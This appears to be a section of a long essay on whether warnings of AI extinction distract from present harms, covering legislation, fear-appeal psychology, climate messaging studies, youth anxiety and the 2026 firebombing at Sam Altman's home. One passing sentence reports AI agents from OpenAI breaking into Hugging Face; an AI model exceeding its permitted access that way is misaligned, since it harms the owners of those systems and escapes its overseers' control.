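Experts' time is harder to trace. A graduate student who spends five years studying how to control a superintelligence can't spend them studying how banks use algorithms to refuse loans, but nobody seems to have counted how many such students would otherwise have studied problems like the loans. Some research helps with both kinds of problem. A method for finding out why a model gave a particular answer could expose racial bias or a hidden goal. Häggström observes that research on large language models has made such overlaps easier to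 see.

### What lawmakers work on

A legislature has limited time, so an emergency can easily push other business aside. The clearest example from 2023 is the international summit on AI safety the British government held that November. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. More than a hundred organisations had complained to the prime minister beforehand that industry voices were crowding out others. The organisers had said from the outset that existing institutions were better placed to deal with problems such as bias and misinformation. That was a good reason for the summit's focus only if those institutions were dealing with them.

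*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But in February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This looks like the neglect of present harms that critics had predicted. Politics may explain it better, though, because three days earlier the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety.

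American laws fit the argument less well. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several on deepfakes. The veto doesn't show how much of the legislature's time the bill took. The 2025 session is better evidence. That September Newsom signed a new law on catastrophic risk, and two weeks later he signed another from the same session, requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a plan for users who talk of suicide.

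Competition should be fiercer in Congress, where few bills of any kind pass. Müller and Spielkamp note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction had access, but not that they displaced other issues. The senators' report of May 2024 was best known for proposing $32 billion a year for AI research and development, which was far from what either side had asked for. In 2025 Congress passed a law making websites remove sexual images posted without consent, including ones made with AI, but it passed no law on extinction.

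More subtly, a law written to prevent catastrophe can leave out present harms. Such laws usually apply only to the largest models, because those seem most likely to escape control. A police force's face-matching software needs far less computing power, so the law would not cover it. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, saying that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. Politicians who have voted for "AI safety" may also think no further legislation is needed.

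### Who gets to set the terms

Some critics would still object even if every budget and law turned out well. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished between speaking to reach an understanding and speaking to get one's way. A person who seeks understanding implicitly claims that the statement is true, that they mean it, and that it is right to say it under the norms they share with the listener, who may challenge any of these claims. Habermas called it a strategic game when someone relies on authority or a hidden agenda instead of better arguments. He thought a moral decision was legitimate only if everyone it affected could take part in the argument.

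Critics have applied these three tests to warnings that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They argue that the warnings fail the test of truth because intelligence belongs to a living person in a shared world, and no amount of computation can produce it. They doubt the sincerity of executives who warn about machines they are racing to build. They also question whether it is right for a few powerful people to decide what everyone else should fear, especially since talk about a technology affects how others fund and regulate it.

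Their objection that the warnings are untrue is the weakest. Even if they are right about what deserves the name "intelligence", a system can do damage without a human kind of understanding. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they understood what they were doing. Their doubt about sincerity applies to some executives, but not to researchers who give the same warning and have nothing to sell. The third objection is the strongest, because people who label data in Nairobi or live beside a data centre have as much at stake as a chief executive but are far less likely to be invited to a summit. Evidence that nobody lost a grant doesn't refute it.

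But Habermas's standard also applies to people who make the distraction argument. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's call for "serious discussion about actual risks". Using the word "actual" assumes that extinction isn't one of them, which is the point in dispute. Telling the other side to stop talking also makes it harder to reach an understanding with them.

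### Rivals or allies

AI ethics studies present harms, and AI safety studies loss of control. In his essay on the quarrel between the two fields, Häggström found that the demands to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. He found that people in AI safety sometimes said extinction mattered more than bias, but they almost never objected to anyone working on bias.

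Häggström takes this as a sign that the hostility is lopsided. It may also reflect a difference in money and influence, because a field with hundreds of millions of dollars and the attention of prime ministers has little reason to complain about one with less.

Häggström is more convincing when he questions the assumption that AI safety and AI ethics compete for a fixed pool of attention and money. Growth in one field may make people take the whole subject more seriously, which could help the other too. He thinks only evidence can show which happens, and considers the evidence so far inconclusive. Besides Grunewald's check, he cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to tackling the problems that AI ethics studies. The increase in concern about immediate harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment also suggests that attention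 to one field may help the other.

Worries about AI plausibly support one another because many of them rest on the belief that companies are releasing systems they don't properly understand or control. Someone who comes to believe this after reading about rogue agents has less reason to trust the same companies' systems to make hiring decisions or talk with children. People worried about extinction and people worried about present harms also have a common opponent in the accelerationists, who would prefer that governments act on neither set of concerns. Häggström argues that the quarrel between the two groups makes little sense unless the accelerationists are taken into account.

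Even Gebru and Torres make an argument that people who fear extinction could accept. According to Jaiswal's summary of their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), nobody can design a system to be safe if its uses are undefined. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but a system meant to do everything has no such specification. Gebru and Torres want developers to build narrower tools, and someone who expects a general system to escape control could want that too. A law requiring developers to state what a system is for, and to show that it is safe for that use before releasing it, would apply to hiring tools as well as to the most powerful models.

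## Whether fear makes people act

People can believe a warning about AI and still do nothing. Jonas and Anders wanted to frighten people because they expected fear to lead to action, while many critics of apocalyptic talk expect frightened people to avoid thinking about the threat. Psychologists have been testing these expectations since the 1950s by studying fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to change behaviour. Most of the messages they have studied are about smoking, dental care and other health topics.

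### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

By the early 1990s, some experiments had found that more frightening messages changed people's behaviour more, while others had found that they did nothing or made things worse. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed a model to explain both results in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied the model to warnings about technology and the environment.

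In Witte's model, someone who hears about a danger first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. Otherwise they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. As long as efficacy seems greater than the threat, they try to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. Once the threat seems greater, they try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating them.

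People switch from one response to the other at what Witte calls the critical point. A person who is fairly confident in a remedy will respond more strongly as a message becomes more frightening, until the danger seems too great for the remedy. After that, more fear makes them give up. A person with complete confidence in the remedy never reaches this point, and a person with none reaches it immediately.

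The model also explains why a calm public may do nothing. In 1988, American officials advised roughly 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. Testing was cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but most people did not respond. They underestimated how serious radon was and assumed their own homes had less of it than average.

Witte places nuclear accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology among the dangers that people find very threatening and feel unable to do anything about. Superintelligent AI would presumably belong with them. Witte thinks people want practical information about such dangers more than reassurance. After Chernobyl, pollsters asked people living near two French nuclear power stations what they wanted to know. 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect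 the public if one happened.

One weakness of the model is the lack of a common scale for threat and efficacy. Researchers can therefore explain a warning's success or failure afterwards by saying that efficacy must have been greater or less than the threat. To test the model properly, they have to vary both threat and efficacy and predict the result.

### What the experiments add up to

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, researchers gave one group a more frightening message than the other, then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the group given the more frightening message moved 0.29 standard deviations further in the direction the message recommended. A randomly chosen person from that group would score higher than a randomly chosen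 person from the other about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

The table shows how the average effect varied. The interval gives the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well, so if it includes zero, there may be no effect.

| Fear appeals | Average effect | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
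| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| About smoking | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.40 | 40 |
| About driving safety | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.33 | 27 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |

Fear appeals worked about twice as well when they told people that the recommended action would help or that they could carry it out. Researchers who disagree about fear itself mostly agree on this point, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Messages also worked better when they asked for a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they asked for a habit, such as exercise. Effects were slightly larger in samples with more women.

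Messages with no statement about efficacy still worked on average, which seems to contradict the idea that fear without a remedy backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude of fear appeals that "there are no identified circumstances under which they backfire". But a message can omit a remedy that people already know. Witte expected people to fall back on their existing beliefs, and most people already know how to stop smoking or make a dental appointment, even if they find it hard. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about dangers that people think nobody can stop. In 2013, Peters, Ruiter and Kok looked only at the few experiments that had varied both threat and efficacy, and found that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

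An average can also hide failures. In a 1966 experiment, a frightening message about lung cancer made smokers much less likely to have a chest X-ray. The effect was −1.57 standard deviations, one of the largest negative results in the collection, though with only 52 smokers the true effect was probably smaller. The smokers may have avoided the X-ray because it could have confirmed what they feared.

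The most relevant comparison for speakers deciding how graphic to be is between moderately and highly frightening messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples that allowed this comparison, and the average difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They suggest that beyond a certain level, more fear adds nothing. The interval is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm from the extra fear, but this research gives campaigners no reason to expect more action if they add graphic details, such as drones hunting the last survivors.

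The effect of a message also seems to depend on what it stresses. Messages that raised only people's sense of how severe a harm was changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (interval −0.08 to 0.42). When messages also raised people's sense of their own susceptibility, the effect on behaviour was clear (0.24 to 0.63). Extinction is as severe as a harm can be, and everyone is susceptible because everyone would die, but a danger to the whole species can feel less personal than a lump found in the shower. In a 1965 experiment that varied who was in danger, messages about a threat to the listener's family changed attitudes considerably (0.84), while messages about a threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01). Each group had fewer than thirty men, so this result is only suggestive.

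Most of these experiments measured responses on the same day, and only 71 of the 248 samples included any measure of whether people felt afraid. The messages may have worked through anger or disgust, or by giving people information. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* raises similar doubts about road-safety campaigns. It cites the psychologists Schwarz and Clore, who argue that we can't tell from someone's fear whether they will run away, check a forecast or sell their shares.

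### The climate studies that both sides quote

Only 13 of the samples concerned the environment or society, so people who argue about apocalyptic framing usually cite climate change research instead. Campaigners have used fear to make climate change harder to ignore, and McQueen (2018) notes that critics consider this undemocratic and counterproductive.

The critics' favourite source is *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), which has been cited more than 1,200 times. It reported two British studies of how people responded to images and other symbols of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention and made the issue seem important, but they also left people feeling distant from it or unable to help. People felt more involved when the images related to their everyday lives and concerns. However, the studies didn't track what people later did, and people who feel helpless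 may still act, for example by voting for a carbon tax.

In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) suggested why dire messages might backfire. Many people believe that the world is basically just, with good people rewarded and bad people punished. A catastrophe that would harm innocent children contradicts this belief, and people can protect the belief by doubting the catastrophe.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the study's first experiment, which involved 97 Berkeley undergraduates. The students answered questions about how just they thought the world was and later read an article about warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed the world was just, the dire ending increased scepticism and the hopeful ending reduced it. Students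 with a weak belief showed no such pattern.

The second experiment had 45 participants, recruited online. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes how half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half unscrambled sentences saying that justice often fails. All of them then received a dire message about warming. Those whose sentences had affirmed justice became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Nobody received a hopeful version, so this experiment tested the explanation for the backfire but not whether adding a solution removes it. Debaters who say that it does are relying on the first experiment, with 97 students.

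That is a very small sample for such a claim. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 375 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Tannenbaum and colleagues' average. Showing that a message affects one kind of person and not another usually takes many more. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to exaggerate it, because only large differences reach statistical significance in a small sample. Feinberg and Willer, with two co-authors, later described their original studies as underpowered and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people (Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*).

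Well-known climate messages of every kind have done less well in larger tests. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Feinberg, repeated studies of three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, and six had statistically significant effects.

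Some evidence that fear motivates people has also failed to replicate. A 2018 experiment found that a threatening message about the climate made young adults more willing to take part in activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, and did not find the effect.

Spence and Pidgeon gave people text based on a United Nations climate report, with maps and pictures of flooding. One version described what people would gain by limiting warming, and the other described what they would lose by failing to. The version about gains produced more positive attitudes towards cutting emissions, but its advantage was smaller because it aroused less fear and people remembered less of it. In this experiment fear seems to have made attitudes more positive, even though the more frightening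 version did worse overall.

The most useful climate study for judging warnings, published by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues in 2024, tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured several responses in the same people. A gloomy account of what climate change is doing to the world increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any of the other ten. The researchers also gave participants a tedious task, searching rows of numbers, and the project paid for a real tree each time someone completed enough of it. None of the eleven made people do more of this work, and people who had read the gloomy message did less.

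Critics and defenders of apocalyptic talk can each cite half of that result. The gloomy message made people more likely to share it, which takes a few seconds, but less likely to put in effort. A campaigner who judged the message by its shares would think it a success. The result is discouraging if the aim is to get millions of people to change their habits. It is less discouraging if the aim is to show politicians that the public cares, because they learn this partly from what people talk about.

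### Alarmed people who act

Evidence from surveys and interviews is more favourable to alarm. Robin Veldman, a scholar of religion and the environment, studied activists who expected an environmental apocalypse and found that this hadn't made them passive. Veldman argued that imagining the end helped them reason morally. For example, driving to the shops does almost no harm by itself, but it matters more to someone who sees it as part of a story about how the world ends.

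National surveys show a similar connection. Since 2008, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities have divided Americans into six groups by their response to global warming, from the "Alarmed" to the "Dismissive". The Alarmed, who made up 18% of adults in the first survey, are the most likely to contact politicians or buy from companies that cut emissions. Anyone who argues that alarm paralyses people has to explain this pattern.

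But this connection doesn't show whether alarm made people active. They may have joined a campaign because a friend did and become alarmed afterwards, or people who follow the news closely may tend to become both alarmed and active. Veldman's activists were also people who hadn't given up, so the study would miss anyone whom the same expectation had driven to despair. And the researchers behind the original survey sorted people into the six groups partly by their actions, so the Alarmed are to some extent active by definition.

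The same caution applies to a study of apocalyptic beliefs described in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026). People's beliefs about the end of the world predicted how they responded to dangers such as climate change and AI. Petrova writes that these stories "dictate" whether people want to prevent a crisis or ignore it, but this finding shows only a correlation. Someone who already dislikes government action may prefer a story in which nothing can be done.

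### Tests of warnings about AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included an alarming text about AI. The researchers were mainly testing whether describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "decides", changes what readers believe about it. It made little or no difference. To check that reading could change anyone's views in a single session, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. This group had 97 people after the researchers excluded those who had failed a reading test.

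After reading the packet, these readers saw AI's effect on society much less positively. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if their views had changed than if they hadn't. They also lost some confidence that testing could make AI safe, though the evidence for this was much weaker, with a ratio of about 37. Their worry about humans losing control of AI didn't clearly change, which is surprising because most warnings of extinction center on that fear.

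Some of the fall in confidence may have come from the questions, because Hou and colleagues asked different ones about testing before and after the reading, and asked them in the same order each time. If the fall is real, the packet made the danger seem worse and one of the main remedies seem weaker. Under Witte's model, that combination should produce denial, but Hou and colleagues didn't measure denial or give the readers anything to do.

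The survey at the Harvard event found larger numbers but is weaker evidence. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median probability rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

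The jump in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median rose 20 points when the middle answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and six moved down. Those who knew only a little about the subject changed the most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimate, but none of the ten who called themselves experts did.

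The survey had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions before and after a different talk, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly expected them to. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and only about half of the 180 who came answered both surveys. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves and acknowledge most of these limits.

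Their question also makes it hard to connect the answers with action, because it asked people to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. Someone who feels hopeful because they expect governments to step in and someone who thinks nothing will stop the companies could both answer 70%. Witte's model predicts that the first would be much more likely to act.

Experts' views seem harder to change. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. These included a vivid scenario from Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and an ordinary news article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. None of the four clearly changed people's views. Field suggests that the experts' worldviews were too settled for a short text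 to change. That may be right, but only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each, so the survey could have missed a small or moderate effect.

All of these studies measured beliefs but not actions, as did Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines. A test of action would not be hard to design. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50, and could have invited them to donate some of it to an AI safety organisation. Researchers could also offer participants a letter to send to their representative, and ask them a month later what else they had done. To test Witte's model, they would need to vary how frightening the message was and, separately, whether it described a remedy that people found believable. The tree-planting result is a good reason to include an action that takes effort, because clicks and opinions may move in the opposite direction from such actions.

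### What carries over from smoking and climate to AI

A smoker who quits becomes safer whatever other smokers do. Someone who gives up flying makes almost no difference to the climate, but can see what they have changed and expect millions of others to do the same. Cancelling a chatbot subscription does not make anyone safer from a runaway superintelligence. If that danger is real, only governments, companies and the people who work for them can do much about it, so most people can act only by influencing them.

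So the best-supported finding, that fear works better with a believable remedy, probably applies to AI too, but the remedy has to be political, which makes it harder to convince people that acting will help. It is easy to believe that you can phone a senator, but you must also believe that the senator will care, that Congress will pass a law and that the law will work even if China doesn't adopt a similar one. A message can raise confidence in the first step and leave people hopeless about the rest.

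Witte's model doesn't handle collective action well. It classes the "angry protests" of people who live beside a nuclear reactor with denial, as a way of controlling fear rather than reducing the danger. But one person can't repair a reactor, and protests have sometimes helped to close one. When only groups can reduce a danger, protesting may be the nearest equivalent of a personal precaution such as putting on sunscreen. A researcher who counted protest as a failure to cope would misread much of what frightened people do about AI.

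The finding about one-time actions suggests asking people to make a single call about a specific bill. But the experiments on one-time actions also dealt with different subjects, which may explain the difference. A treaty would also need support for years. The finding that extra fear adds little may also apply here, but it comes from only 21 samples, none about a danger to the whole species.

The climate evidence on backfire is too weak to apply to AI with any confidence. Even if Feinberg and Willer were right that dire climate warnings backfire by threatening people's belief in a just world, warnings about AI might not threaten that belief in the same way. People can easily see an AI disaster as reckless companies getting what they deserve, although it would also kill everyone else.

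A speaker can follow the advice to offer a remedy only as far as honesty allows. A campaigner who thinks a treaty has a one-in-ten chance of working can't honestly tell people that it will save them, even if the promise would make them more active. They can say that the chance is worth taking and explain what would improve it. None of the experiments described here tested a remedy that the speaker admitted would probably fail, which is the only kind many people who warn about AI can offer.

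Engineers and legislators may be a more important audience than the public. An engineer at an AI company can report a fault or refuse to release a system, and a senator can introduce a bill, so both can do more about the risk than a frightened voter. Field's respondents were closer to this group than most people are, and they found a sober explanation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell somewhat more convincing than the other readings. One respondent dismissed a reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

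## Despair and violence

A warning that leaves most listeners unmoved could still do serious harm to a few. Critics fear that talk of extinction makes some people give up on their own futures, and that it could persuade somebody to kill. To support either claim, they have to show that the talk caused the harm. Despair can also come from the danger itself, illness or unemployment, and people with no theory about the end of the world have attacked executives.

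### Young people who think humanity is doomed

The best-known evidence on despair concerns climate change. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Asked whether climate change made them think that "humanity is doomed", 56% said yes. 39% said they were hesitant to have children, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. The invitation didn't reveal the topic, so people who worried about the climate had no special reason to take part. Avaaz, a campaign group, paid for the survey but had no role in the analysis.

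It is still easy to read too much into the 56%. Participants could answer only yes, no or "prefer not to say", so a passing gloomy thought counted as much as a settled conviction. The survey also did not define "doomed". The results for individual countries suggest that the phrase is a poor measure of suffering. Nigerians were the least likely to call humanity doomed (42%), but 66% of them said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. Among Americans, 46% called humanity doomed and 26% reported harm to their daily lives.

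Hickman and colleagues didn't measure what participants had read or heard about climate change, so the survey can't show whether apocalyptic talk produced the gloom. A young person in the Philippines may fear climate change because of typhoons. The researchers put much of the blame on governments. Participants who felt betrayed by governments had more negative thoughts about the climate, with a correlation of 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation fell to 0.32 when the researchers allowed for how worried people were. But feeling reassured by governments also correlated with more disruption to daily life (0.21), almost as strongly as feeling betrayed did (0.25), which fits this explanation badly. Perhaps some participants were more inclined to agree with any statement in the survey.

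In *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, Ritchie cites the survey to argue that we should give young people a different message. A more hopeful message might well help them, but that would need a separate test. Researchers could give some students a bleak account of the climate and others a sober account of the same facts, then ask about their sleep, mood and plans some weeks later. An ethics committee might object to an experiment that could make teenagers despair. It would have less reason to object if researchers instead recruited people who already read a lot of apocalyptic material and offered half of them something calmer.

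### Losing a job or losing the world

Anxiety about AI is even harder to trace to talk of extinction, because people have other major reasons for it. In a Harvard poll of Americans aged 18 to 29 in the autumn of 2025, 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. A student who abandons a computer science degree because they expect that no one will hire programmers is responding to a warning about jobs, and whether that warning is true doesn't depend on whether AI causes extinction.

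Some people have changed their lives because they fear extinction. Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, told Forbes in 2025 about leaving for fear of not being "alive to graduate". Nate Soares told The Atlantic the same year that he had stopped saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. If they are wrong about the danger, Blair could end up without a degree and Soares without a pension. But neither has given up. Blair took work with the Center for AI Safety, and Soares runs an organisation that campaigns to stop the technology. Their choices show that fear of extinction can change people's lives, but not that it ruins them.

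None of the researchers who gave people alarming headlines or the "Doomsday" packet followed up to see whether those people slept worse or dropped out of university. In a useful study, researchers would ask about jobs and extinction separately, and would ask what people had been reading before they became anxious. The study would also have to run for years to cover decisions about children, because people who tell a pollster that they are hesitant to have a child may have one anyway. Those who blame AI may also be hesitating for other reasons, such as the rent.

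### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The claim that doom talk leads to violence rests largely on one case, which was still before the courts in July 2026. In a sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's property in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, where he hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested him there and found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document.

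Villalobos writes that Moreno-Gama apparently wrote the document, which has three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", says that he killed or tried to kill Altman, lists the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors, and explains that if he is going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example". The second discusses "our impending extinction". The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived.

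Reporters soon found Moreno-Gama's earlier writings. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes messages in which he called AI development "a race to the grave" and used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Fortune (2026) reports that an account linked to him posted in December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to KRDO, he had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

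Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that in US law includes firebombs. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* also lists eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. The Associated Press (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

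The two sides disagree about his state of mind. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, described a man who "understood what he believed his mission to be". Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes his public defender, Diamond Ward, calling the case "a property crime at best". Ward also said that the defendant had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI (Newsday, 2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the court heard in July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment in place of prosecution. Ward said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defence wasn't seeking that option for now. When the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, no court had decided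 whether he did what prosecutors allege, or why.

Two days after the firebombing, somebody fired a gun near Altman's home. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge, and OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with Altman, so it is not evidence about the effects of doom talk. A few days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". That shooting is evidence that people can turn violent over AI for reasons other than doom talk.

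### What the rhetoric contributed

If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, ideas about extinction gave him a reason and a target, but he might have hurt somebody without them. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work on the "AI technopanic" appears earlier, read his posts and saw "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, replied in effect that nobody yet knows how much the rhetoric changed him and how much he was already troubled and sought it out. The order of events would help to settle this. Weiss-Blatt's account would be stronger if Moreno-Gama began to think of violence only after he had absorbed the warnings, and weaker if an illness had already led him to other causes.

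Illness and ideology can also work together. In 2015 Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 terrorists who acted alone with members of terrorist groups. About a third of the lone actors had a history of mental illness, compared with a few per cent of the group members. A delusional person still takes material from somewhere, and public talk about the end of the world offers plenty of it. So Weiss-Blatt could be partly right about the rhetoric even if the defence is right about the psychosis.

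Within a day of the attack, Altman wrote that he thought words had played a part in it. He mentioned an "incendiary" article about him, a long *New Yorker* investigation of his honesty, and later said he regretted using that word. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that he called fear of AI "justified" but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

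In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, the journalist Casey Newton pointed out that Altman had supplied some of that rhetoric himself. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he signed the statement on extinction. Newton added that none of this meant Altman deserved to be attacked. But Altman's statements do make it hard to blame only the campaigners for the fire somebody set at his house, since a frightened reader could have got the same idea from him.

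The campaigners condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). About two years before the attack, Moreno-Gama had joined the public Discord chat server of PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages there, none of them an explicit call to violence. Moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He attended no events and had no role in the group, which banned him after the attack.

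PauseAI also argued that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible and resembles the finding that fear appeals work better when they offer a believable remedy. But Moreno-Gama had found such a movement and it had warned him, and if the charges are true, that didn't stop him. We can learn little from one failure about how many other people the group has steered towards petitions.

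Robert Wright (2026) offers a rival explanation in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*. He suspects that seeing rich investors and executives block regulation drives some believers to extremes, because it makes lawful action look hopeless. He acknowledges that he has no more evidence about Moreno-Gama's mind than Weiss-Blatt has. More usefully, he separates two questions that people confused in the days after the attack, when OpenAI's policy chief and a White House adviser publicly blamed the "doomers". Wright thinks that speakers aren't morally responsible for crimes they never encouraged, but that it is still fair to ask whether their words made those crimes more likely.

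### Killing as self-defence

The most serious form of the charge is that anyone who believes the warnings and thinks clearly ought to conclude that killing is justified. Most legal systems allow deadly force against an attacker who is about to kill someone, if nothing milder would stop the attack. If Altman and his rivals are about to kill eight billion people, the argument goes, then stopping them by force is defence of others. After the firebombing, critics challenged believers with this argument. Mowshowitz collects examples, including one person who wrote that on the believers' premises "assassinations are clearly justified", and several who called believers cowards or frauds for condemning the attack.

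The argument requires not only the premise that AI will kill everyone, but also that a particular person is the attacker, that killing that person would prevent the catastrophe, and that no lawful course remains. Warnings of extinction supply the scale of the harm, and the more urgent ones add a sense that time has run out, but the other premises have to come from elsewhere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues that killing AI executives or researchers wouldn't work because none of them is indispensable. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if one company collapsed, its competitors would buy its chips. Blocking a coal plant reduces carbon emissions a little, but Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of humanity. He thinks only a ban covering every country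 would help, and that violence makes such a ban harder to achieve by frightening the public and politicians whose support it needs.

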